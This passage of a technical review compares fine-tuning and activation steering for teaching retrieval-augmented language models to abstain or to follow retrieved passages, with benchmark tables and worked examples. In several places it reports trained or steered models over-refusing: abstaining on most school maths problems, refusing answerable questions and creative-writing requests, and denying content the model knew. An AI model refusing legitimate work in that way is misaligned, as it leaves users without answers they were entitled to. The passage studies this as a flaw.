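| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 made the model abstain on another 9.7% of questions and reduced the share it answered correctly by 6.1 points. About 63% of the answers it gave up would therefore have been right, as expected if it had declined questions on which its chance of being right was between 50% and 75%. When the threshold rose from 25% to 50%, only about 13% of the answers it gave up would have been right, which is below the expected range. Even so, the model's behaviour changed with the reward, whereas stating a threshold in the prompt had almost no effect on the small models Moon tested. However,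 each threshold requires a separate training run.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their evaluation score also gives abstentions 0. If the evaluation gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with a half-point reward would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much an application values abstention, so a hospital and a quiz app would have good reasons to choose different ones.

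### Weighing memory against documents

A model can be uncertain because it can't recall the answer or because the retrieved passages don't contain it. TruthRL's reward doesn't distinguish between the two. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) try to represent the reliability of the model's memory and of the passages separately.

Like Dai and colleagues, they sort questions into four groups, here by whether the model's memory holds the answer and whether the passages do. They then train the model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one. If either source has the answer, the preferred reply is the correct answer, and "I don't know" is among the rejected ones. If neither has it, the preferred reply is "I don't know", and the rejected replies include the correct answer, to discourage lucky guesses.

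Two small networks, called heads, estimate which group a question belongs to. One reads the model's activations with the passages in the prompt, and the other reads them with the question alone. Each head produces an amount of evidence, e, for each of the four groups, which ERA converts into beliefs and a separate measure of uncertainty:

belief in a group = e / S

uncertainty = 4 / S

S is the total evidence plus 4. With no evidence, S is 4 and uncertainty is 1. With 12 units of evidence for one group and none for the others, S is 16, the belief in that group is 0.75 and uncertainty is 0.25. An ordinary classifier would give each group 25% both when it had no evidence and when it had strong but evenly divided evidence. ERA distinguishes these cases by their uncertainty. With 9 units of evidence for every group, the four beliefs are equal but uncertainty is 0.1.

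ERA then calculates a conflict score from the two heads:

conflict = M₊P₋ + M₋P₊

M is the head that receives only the question, and P is the head that also receives the passages. The plus sign marks the belief that the question has support, and the minus sign marks the belief that it doesn't. If M₊ is 0.7, M₋ is 0.1, P₊ is 0.1 and P₋ is 0.8, the conflict is 0.57. Training gives extra weight to examples like this one if the passage head has little uncertainty.

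The conflict score is narrower than its name suggests because it can miss disagreements between what the model learned in training and what the passages say. ERA labels a question as supported whenever the passages contain the answer, regardless of what the model learned. The question-only head doesn't receive the passages, so it effectively predicts whether the search will find the answer. If the model learned that the answer is Keller but the passage names Osei, the conflict score may still be low.

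Shin and colleagues tested ERA on three sets of factual questions, with three Wikipedia passages for each question. Their strongest baseline was Divide-Then-Align (DTA), which trains on the same four groups without the evidence heads. The paper doesn't give a hallucination rate, but its precision and recall figures imply these approximate percentages:

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
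|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DTA | 35 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ERA | 38 | 44 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, DTA | 31 | 24 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B, ERA | 45 | 16 | 39 |

Compared with DTA, an earlier training method, ERA reduced Llama's wrong answers by 11 points, mostly through extra abstentions. On Qwen, it reduced wrong answers by 6 points while abstentions also fell, so the improvement came entirely from more correct answers. Qwen still got almost half of its answers wrong. These comparisons show only what ERA adds to DTA, because the paper's main results don't include the untrained models answering freely.

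ERA's results are weakest when the passages contain the answer and the model's memory doesn't, which is the case that matters most for a RAG system. Here Llama answered correctly 37% of the time with ERA and 32% with DTA, and Qwen 45% and 32%. So a model that remembers Keller would often fail to answer correctly from a current page that names Osei. When only the model's memory held the answer, ERA raised Qwen's accuracy from 38% to 61% but left Llama's at about 50%.

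### Beyond the training questions

Models trained with ConfQA on DBpedia also abstained more on SimpleQA, and models trained with TruthRL on CRAG also improved on three other datasets. But all these datasets consist of short factual questions, so a model could do well on them by learning behavior that fails on other kinds of tasks.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained models on three sets of questions and held back a fourth, WebQuestions, to test how much of a gain carries over to an unfamiliar set. For each training question, they sampled six answers and used them to describe the model's state to it in words. They counted the model as having the knowledge if any of the six answers was right, and as honest if all six meant the same thing, even if all six were wrong.

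The truthfulness score counts correct answers to known questions and refusals of unknown ones. On the three familiar sets, Llama-3-8B averaged 38.2% with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and 45.7% with FAITH, a gain of 7.5 points. On WebQuestions the gain was 2.8 points, from 31.2% to 34.0%, and FAITH scored only one point higher there than UAlign, an earlier method that gives the model numerical confidence scores. Mistral-7B gained more on WebQuestions, from 34.3% to 40.4%, but a version of FAITH without reinforcement learning or retrieval scored 41.8%.

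The truthfulness score combines correct answers and refusals, but correct answers seem to explain most of the gain. On TriviaQA, one of the familiar sets, Llama's accuracy on known questions rose from 70.8% to 84.2%. If the same questions counted as known both times, that increase alone would have raised the truthfulness score by slightly more than the actual gain. The reward also supports this explanation, because a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer to the same question. A correct answer earns one point, and the model's state on the question adds a bonus or penalty of up to two points, but that state is the same for every answer to the question.

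Becker and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including biographies, questions with false premises and creative writing. Their training data were 3,468 ordinary requests with human-written replies. In their main method, Recall Rewrite, they split each reply into claims. They then asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers to each. If the model couldn't recall a claim consistently, they removed it from the reply. If too little remained, they replaced the reply with a refusal.

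In biographies of 500 people, Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the model's claims, up from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain came from writing less. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, supported claims fell by half (from 5,061 to 2,561), and unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. Becker and colleagues found that most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had made things up.

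A controlled version of the experiment shows that facts unknown to the model in the training replies affect this behaviour. The researchers kept the prompts and the 302 refusals in the training data fixed, and varied the share of factual claims in the other replies that were known to the model. The trained model refused to write 13 biographies when half the claims were known and 214 when all were. The number of refusals in the training data can't explain this difference, though the replies also differed somewhat in length.

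Recall Rewrite also made the model more cautious on new kinds of question, but the model refused too many answerable ones. In one test, researchers made questions unanswerable by replacing a noun with an invented concept. The model refused 79% of these after Recall Rewrite, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the published precision implies that it also refused about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for creative writing that didn't depend on facts.

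R-tuning can fail more severely outside its training domain. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG using the version of R-tuning with "I don't know" as a target, then gave it school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, whereas Llama had solved 83.0% before this training. Llama trained with TruthRL solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG answers, the model solved only 16.3% and never abstained. R-tuning may therefore have both made the model refuse too often and weakened its reasoning.

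### What counts as knowing an answer

Training labels can cause over-refusal. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of six attempts. FAITH would label the question as known. ConfQA uses a single attempt, so it would label the same question "unsure" five times out of six. IDK, an older method, requires at least four right answers out of five and would almost certainly label it unknown. In Huang and colleagues' tests, IDK produced the fewest wrong answers of any method, at most 1.5%, but on CRAG it answered only 20.7% of questions correctly.

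Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, argue that a model's failures don't reliably show what it has learned. They used Pythia, a model whose training text is public, and searched that text for the answers to trivia questions. The method behind IDK labels a question unanswerable unless the model always answers it correctly. Kusuma and colleagues found that the training text contained the answer to 94.7% of the questions that this rule labelled unanswerable. A language model judged whether each document contained the answer, and human annotators agreed with it 83% of the time.

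This doesn't show that 94.7% of the labels were wrong in practice, because a model may be unable to recall a fact that appeared in its training text, and it should then admit that it doesn't know. But if the model sometimes recalls the answer, training it to refuse discards knowledge that a better prompt or a relevant passage might have helped it recall. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* describes this as a failure to express knowledge, which needs a different remedy from a lack of knowledge.

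### What training saves and what it costs to maintain

The best argument for training is that the model learns from its own successes and failures when to abstain, and the system doesn't have to draw repeated samples, run a probe or edit activations at run time. A developer can therefore run the trained model with the same software as before. The decision can also depend on the question and the passages together, as it does in TruthRL with retrieval, rather than on a fixed shift of the activations in one direction.

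Some of the methods need more than a trained answering model. ConfQA's lowest error rates require an extra instruction in the prompt, which adds almost no computation. FAITH runs one model to estimate what the answering model knows and another to correct its answer using retrieved passages. The correction step usually helped, but on SciQ's science questions it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

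A more lasting problem is that the labels describe one model at one time, and they can go out of date even during training. When Wei and colleagues added a reward for abstaining on questions that the model had failed 256 times before training began, TruthRL's average three-way score for Llama with retrieval fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels no longer matching what the model knew. The ordinary TruthRL reward avoids this by scoring the answers the model gives as it learns, but a developer who moves to a new model still has to train again.

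Facts that change after training cause a different problem. If DBpedia named Keller as head of the institute when the developer made the labels, and the model's answer matched, ConfQA would have trained the model to answer "Keller" confidently, and it would still do so after Osei's appointment. Updating the document index can't correct this unless the system searches despite the model's confidence, as ConfRAG does for facts it identifies as changeable.

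New documents can also make a learned refusal wrong. ERA trains a model to reply "I don't know" when neither its memory nor the passages contain the answer. If the developer later adds a page with the answer, the model should use it, but may have learned to refuse that kind of question without checking the passages. Shin and colleagues found signs of this when they tested DTA on news events from 2010 to 2025. DTA refused too many questions it could have answered, and ERA's F1 score for answers was roughly double DTA's. A developer could test for the problem directly by adding the missing pages to a trained model's index and counting how often it still refuses.

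## Side-by-side trials of steering and training

Most studies of steering or fine-tuning compare the modified model with the original. A developer can't choose between the two methods by comparing scores across these studies, because the models, questions and documents differ. The developer needs a trial that tests both methods on the same task.

### What a fair trial holds fixed

A fair comparison of steering and fine-tuning needs the same base model and the same retrieved documents for both methods. The comparison of CtrlA with the fine-tuned Self-RAG, for example, used different base models and different documents.

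In a side-by-side trial, steering and fine-tuning also need the same labelled data. Inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method, beat fine-tuning when each had about 41 questions, but a trial with several amounts of data would show whether fine-tuning catches up when both methods have more.

Coverage matters because a model can lower its error rate by declining more questions. The last condition is the computing budget, for preparation as well as for answering. Huang points out that adding a vector may take little computation, but finding the right layer and strength may take a lot. Huang recommends reporting the computation for preparation and for answering separately and, where the task permits, comparing methods at the same coverage or the same waiting time.

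### ContextFocus and Context-DPO

*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most direct trials for RAG. Its steering method is meant to make a model follow retrieved context when it conflicts with the model's memory.

They built the vector from 1,501 questions in NQ-Swap, a dataset whose passages give a false answer on purpose. One question asks who played Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*, and its passage names Mirai Nagasu instead of Rob Reiner. The model read each question twice, once with the passage and an instruction to answer from it, and once alone. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the last token of the two prompts:

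v = average of [h(instruction, passage, question) − h(question)]

The researchers used 20 wordings of the instruction so that the vector would not depend on one phrasing. Both the passage and the instruction contributed to the vector's effect. On NQ-Swap, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time. The rate rose to 67.0% with a vector based on the passage alone, 64.0% with one based on the instruction alone, and 75.4% with the combined vector.

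ContextFocus tested steering at every layer on 200 other questions and kept the best layer, which was layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B. It adds 2v to that layer's activation for each token the model writes. At a strength of 3, the model followed the passage less often than at 2, and at 4, more than half of the replies contained noticeable repetition.

The main trial used ConFiQA, a set of questions whose passages contain made-up facts. One passage states that Batman originated in France and that the official language of France is Irish. A reply succeeds if it gives the passage's answer without denying it.

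Anand and colleagues compared ContextFocus with three alternatives. Context-DPO fine-tunes the model, here on 13,500 ConFiQA examples, to prefer replies that agree with the passage. COIECD changes the token probabilities during decoding. The third alternative is a prompt that presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table gives the percentage of replies that succeeded, with 1,500 questions of each type.

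| Llama-3.1-8B | One step | Several steps, one false fact | Several steps, several false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, unchanged model | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 |
| Standard prompt, COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 |
| Standard prompt, Context-DPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 |
| Standard prompt, ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| Opinion prompt, unchanged model | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| Opinion prompt, COIECD | 69.7 | 41.9 | 36.6 |
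| Opinion prompt, Context-DPO | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 |
| Opinion prompt, ContextFocus | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 |

Steering beat fine-tuning on two of the three question types with the standard prompt, but fine-tuning did better on all three with the opinion prompt. The researchers repeated the trial on Mistral-7B. Across both models and both prompts, Context-DPO, the fine-tuning method, did better than steering in nine of 12 comparisons.

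The opinion prompt alone did about as well on one-step questions as steering with the standard prompt. On Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B, it beat steering on both types of multi-step question. Combining the prompt with steering worked best on those two models, but on Llama-3.1-8B, adding the prompt lowered the steered model's score on multi-step questions by about 5 points.

The trial used the same base models and passages for every method, but the training data differed. ContextFocus used NQ-Swap. Context-DPO used ConFiQA, which should have helped it because ConFiQA was also the test benchmark for both methods. But when Anand and colleagues built the steering vector from the same 13,500 ConFiQA examples, Llama scored only 55.1%, 43.6% and 25.6%, all below Context-DPO's scores with the standard prompt.

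Fine-tuning outperformed steering when both methods used the same data. Extra examples made almost no difference to steering, since the vector from 1,500 ConFiQA examples was nearly identical to the one from 13,500, but the choice of dataset mattered much more. The trial didn't include a version of Context-DPO trained on NQ-Swap, so it's unclear whether those examples help steering in particular or would help fine-tuning as well.

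The methods also differed in coverage, the share of replies that gave either the passage's answer or the remembered one. With the opinion prompt and several false facts, ContextFocus gave the passage's answer in 48.6% of replies and the remembered answer in 10.3%, while Context-DPO's figures were 59.1% and 17.3%. At least 41% of the steered model's replies therefore counted as neither, compared with 24% for the fine-tuned model. Those replies could be refusals, wrong names or unfinished reasoning, and the published scores don't distinguish between them.

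Preparation took 0.22 hours for ContextFocus, which used 1,500 examples, and 5.58 hours for Context-DPO, which used 13,500. Most of this 25-fold difference comes from the amount of data. With 1,500 examples, Context-DPO took 0.53 hours, and with 13,500, ContextFocus took 1.97 hours. The ContextFocus times cover computing the steering vectors and don't appear to include the search for the best layer.

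Steered Llama also answered faster than the version fine-tuned with Context-DPO, taking 1.25 seconds on average compared with 1.80. It was faster because its answers were shorter, averaging 16 tokens compared with 28. COIECD took 5 seconds because it runs the model several times.

With either method, the model did not have to judge whether the passage was reliable. When a passage gave Irish as the official language of France, the unsteered model objected that the language is French, and the steered model answered "Irish". The same vector also corrected an outdated memory. Given a page naming Brian Niccol as head of Starbucks, the unsteered model still named Kevin Johnson, and the steered model answered "Brian Niccol". Context-DPO also trains the model to follow the passage, so this trial compares two ways of increasing faithfulness and doesn't show which makes a model more honest.

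### How context-aware decoding can favour a wrong date

COIECD builds on context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced. CAD runs the model with and without the passage and compares the probabilities of the next token:

CAD score = p(with passage) × [p(with passage) / p(without passage)]^α

The system divides each score by the total so that the results add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the passage more influence. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions with a knowledge conflict.

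Suppose a user asks in which year Osei became head of the institute. The right answer is 2024, which the model recalls, but the retrieved page misprints it as 2021. If only three tokens are possible and α is 1, the probabilities might be:

| Next token | Without the page | With the page | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2021 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 2019 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

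The page makes "2021" four times as likely, so its score is 0.40 × 4 = 1.6. The score for "2024" is 0.50 × 0.50/0.60, or about 0.42, and for "2019" it is about 0.03. Ordinary decoding would most likely have produced the right year, 2024, despite the misprint, but CAD gives 2021 a probability of 78%. Huang warns about this kind of error. If the page were right and the model's memory wrong, the same calculation would correct the model's mistake.

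In Shi and colleagues' tests, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's exact matches from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original questions, whose passages were true. CAD helped FLAN-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions, less. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original questions.

Steering did much better than CAD in a later comparison. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tested both on NQ-Swap questions for which the model had ignored the passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, CAD changed the answer to the passage's version 14.7% of the time, compared with 16.0% for worked examples in the prompt and 48.8% for SPARE, an earlier method that steers many SAE features at once. Because the test included only questions on which the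 unsteered model had failed, these scores don't measure how often each method would spoil answers that already followed the passage.

Zhang and colleagues also found that many of SPARE's features were redundant. Their method targets features that many other features activate, and on Gemma-2-9B it steered only eight such features. They report that it improved accuracy by 18% on average over the best method that steers features in bulk.

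A decoder can also be told which source the user wants. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, add this choice to the CAD formula:

score = p(original prompt) × [p(passage) / p(memory)]^λ

Here p(passage) comes from a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage, and p(memory) comes from prompts without the passage. A positive λ favours the passage and a negative λ favours memory. The system starts with a 90% preference for the passage if the user asks for an answer strictly from the document, and a 30% preference if the user wants the truth. It then adjusts λ according to how confident the model is with each source and how much the two disagree.

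Jin and colleagues report gains of up to 65.4 percentage points over ordinary RAG on questions with false passages. But the model may well remember the true answers to those questions, so a preference for memory should help. If the model remembers Keller and a current page names Osei, the same preference could make the answer worse. The method also needs several predictions for each token, including three from differently worded memory prompts.

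### A wider comparison with AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on a much larger range of tasks, none of them about honesty. With each method, they tried to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its reply to an ordinary instruction. They used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model.

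Methods that learn from labels had the same small dataset to draw on, with 144 examples per concept, half of them containing it. SAEs instead learned their features from unlabelled text. A language-model judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

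A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question. The researchers chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Most steering methods did worse than both, and SAE features did worse than a simple difference between average activations. The exception was Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, which was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. It trains a vector to make the desired replies more likely instead of averaging activations.

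Methods based on activations did best at a second task, detecting whether a text contained a concept. As with truth probes, finding a property in the activations was easier than using it to control the model's output.

AxBench holds the base model and the labelled data fixed more consistently than the ContextFocus trial does. But it has no retrieved documents and gives no credit for abstaining. The success of prompting may not carry over to honesty. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, but Moon found that small models barely responded when told to abstain below a stated confidence.

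Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench understated how well SAEs perform. They found that SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They got this result by using labelled examples to select and name the features, which gives up some of the advantage of learning from unlabelled text. They call their work a partial rebuttal. SAEs would still rank behind prompting in AxBench's original results even if they matched LoRA.

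### Does a conflict direction carry over?

A steering vector is more useful if it also works on conflicts unlike those used to build it. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors do this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They chose questions that each model answered correctly from memory in five wordings but got wrong after reading a false passage. They then subtracted the average activations with the passage from those without it:

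v = average h(question) − average h(passage, question)

The vector v is close to the negative of the passage-only ContextFocus vector. Adding v makes the model rely more on its memory, and subtracting it makes the model rely more on the passage. Lou and colleagues chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, and edited only the last token of the prompt.

To test whether the steering vector worked on other datasets, they chose the vector and its strength using NQ-Swap, then applied them unchanged to four others. The table shows how often the steered Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer from the intended source, and the gain over the unsteered model in percentage points.

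| Dataset | Steered towards memory | Gain | Steered towards the passage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 83.9% | +68.1 | 90.8% | +9.4 |
| MemoTrap | 75.4% | +8.7 | 53.3% | +23.3 |
| MacNoise | 60.0% | +13.8 | 34.1% | +7.1 |
| CounterFact | 38.9% | +3.2 | 60.7% | +0.7 |

Steering moved the answers in the intended direction on every dataset, but by very different amounts. It had a large effect on ParaConflict, which partly uses long, coherent passages about a false fact. It also worked on MemoTrap, which asks the model to end a familiar saying with an unexpected word. On CounterFact's simple false statements, it changed at most about 3% of answers.

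The direction may reflect the presence of any passage more than a conflict, because most of the steering effect didn't require a conflict in the examples. When Lou and colleagues steered towards memory on ParaConflict, a vector built from conflicting passages raised the rate from 15.9% to 86.5%, and one built from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%.

They also tested the direction on retrieved documents. On RGB, steering towards the passage raised Llama's score from 62% to 82%, compared with 69% for ContextFocus. The RGB documents in this test were deliberately false, so the gain is in faithfulness to the passage. CRAG is a more realistic test for RAG because its retrieved pages can be long, out of date or only partly relevant. The four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points on CRAG, which is close to the reported margins of error.

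Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly, steering towards the passage lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points, depending on the dataset, and steering towards memory lowered it by 2 to 19 points. Applying either vector to every question would therefore introduce errors.

The trial independently tests ContextFocus. With it, Llama followed the passage on NQ-Swap 56.8% of the time, up from 49.4%. The original paper reported a larger gain, about 20 points, but used different scoring. Lou and colleagues' vector reached only 55.5% on Llama, but it beat ContextFocus by 7 to 14 points on the other three models. They didn't include a fine-tuned model, so the trial can't show how steering compares with training.

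### Combining a probe with training

Steering and fine-tuning can also be combined, with one part of the system reading the activations and another changing the weights. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, *Findings of ACL*, July 2026) describes one such hybrid, ProbeRAG.

ProbeRAG uses GPT-4o to break the retrieved context into short statements, and keeps those most similar to the question. The model then reads each statement, and a probe uses the model's activations to predict whether the statement conflicts with what the model learned in training. ProbeRAG puts special markers around the statements the probe flags as conflicting.

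Fine-tuning teaches the model to pay more attention to the marked statements. It minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

total = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × attention error

The attention error is the average of 1 minus the attention from later tokens to the marked ones. If its weight, λ, is too high, the model attends too little to the question and the rest of the context. Performance was best with λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

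The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one. SQuAD here is a version that includes factual conflicts.

| Llama-3.1-8B | ConFiQA, one step | ConFiQA, several false facts | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 49.0 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| CAD | 38.1 | 11.4 | 41.8 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 67.7 | 45.8 |
| ProbeRAG without the probe | 86.4 | 79.3 | 44.1 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 87.7 | 53.3 |

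ProbeRAG scored far above Context-DPO. When the researchers removed the probe, ProbeRAG kept most of its lead on ConFiQA, but its SQuAD score fell below the unchanged model's. CAD lowered the same model's scores on all three datasets, although it had helped the older LLaMA models in Shi and colleagues' tests.

Varying the probe's quality gives better evidence that it helps. On FaithEval, another test of conflicts, the system's F1 score (which rewards partial matches) was 61.7 without a probe, 60.3 with one that guessed at random, and 74.4 with one that was right 87% of the time. The probe was trained on a different dataset, MQuAKE, and still worked on the others, though its accuracy fell from 97% to between 82% and 88%.

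Gao and colleagues used the same base models for every method, and trained those that needed training on the same part of ConFiQA. But ProbeRAG also had MQuAKE's labels and a cleaned-up context, which the other methods lacked. When Llama-3-8B replaced GPT-4o for the clean-up, ProbeRAG's one-step score fell only from 91.7% to 89.8%, so GPT-4o's strength explains little of the result. Removing the clean-up altogether lowered the score to 87.5%. Gao and colleagues didn't report coverage or a matched computing budget, and they included no steering baseline.

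Fine-tuning methods differ too much for one to represent them all. On one-step ConFiQA questions, Context-DPO left Qwen3-8B's score almost unchanged, at 63.9%, compared with 64.2% before training. CANOE, which trains with reinforcement learning, raised it to 86.5%. With Mistral, CANOE reached 90.7% and Context-DPO 52.7%. Anand and colleagues compared steering only with Context-DPO, so a stronger training method might have beaten ContextFocus by a wider margin.

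ProbeRAG also shares a weakness with the methods it combines. The probe detects a conflict between the model's memory and the retrieved passage but not which is right, and training then directs the model towards the passage. If the model correctly recalls Osei and the retriever finds an old page naming Keller, the probe should flag the old claim and the model would give it more attention.

### Costs, access and side effects

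The table lists the practical differences, using figures from the same trial where they exist. "None" in the last column means no trial discussed here measured both approaches under the same conditions.

| | Steering | Fine-tuning | Matched measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Must read and edit activations during every answer | Must change the weights, then runs the model normally | Not applicable |
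| Labelled data | ContextFocus used 1,501 examples, plus 200 to choose the layer | Context-DPO used 13,500 examples | With the same 13,500, fine-tuning scored higher |
| Preparation | 0.22 hours for 1,500 examples, 1.97 for 13,500 | 0.53 hours for 1,500 examples, 5.58 for 13,500 | Yes, apparently without the layer search |
| Time per answer | 1.25 seconds (Llama), 1.18 (Mistral) | 1.80 seconds (Llama), 2.07 (Mistral) | Yes, but the answers differed in length |
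| Reversal | Stop adding the vector, even between two questions | Restore the old weights or remove the LoRA matrices | None |
| Other abilities | Steering towards the passage cost 8 to 15 points on questions without a conflict | ConfQA left exam scores unchanged, while R-tuning ruined school mathematics | None with retrieval |
| Over-refusal | Steering one SAE feature made a model refuse a question its passage answered | R-tuning raised it from 36% to 68% with irrelevant passages | None |

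Outside retrieval, ITI's original trial found that steering worsened ordinary text prediction and that fine-tuning, which included practice on such text, did not.

The missing comparison on over-refusal is a serious gap, because steering a model towards the passage can also cause refusals. Anand and colleagues gave a model a passage about the first Harry Potter book and asked about the prophecy in the fifth. The unsteered model answered at length from memory, while the steered model replied that there was no prophecy in the text. That reply is right for a user who wants answers only from the document, but for anyone else it is an over-refusal if the model could have answered correctly.

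For a fair comparison, researchers could use the same examples to steer one copy of a model and fine-tune another. They would give both copies the same useful, irrelevant and outdated pages, and adjust them until both answered the same share of questions. They could then count each copy's wrong answers and how often it refused questions that the original model could answer.

### How each side can answer the other

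The main objection to steering is that a fixed push is applied in the same way whether the retrieved page is good or bad. Its supporters can reply that the push can vary, because Lou and colleagues' vector works in both directions, so a system could steer towards a current page and away from an old one. They can also point out that Context-DPO has the same fault, since it builds the preference for the passage into the weights.

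A steering system still needs a separate component to choose the direction for each question, and methods such as QRAE have to train one. Supporters of fine-tuning can argue that training can teach the model to make that choice itself, as TruthRL does for abstention.

Critics of fine-tuning object that it is slow and has to be repeated after every model upgrade. Its supporters can reply that steering vectors are also tied to one model. ContextFocus needed a different layer in each of the three models, and ITI made some newer models less truthful. With equal data, Context-DPO took less than three times as long to prepare as the steering vectors.

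Supporters of steering can reply that it needs less data than fine-tuning. Building a ContextFocus vector took about 13 minutes and 1,500 examples, and a developer can switch it off for a single question without loading another model. This matters most to developers who have to support many models or change a system's behaviour often. If a commercial model doesn't expose its weights or activations, developers can't use either approach and have to rely on the prompt, which sometimes did better than steering.
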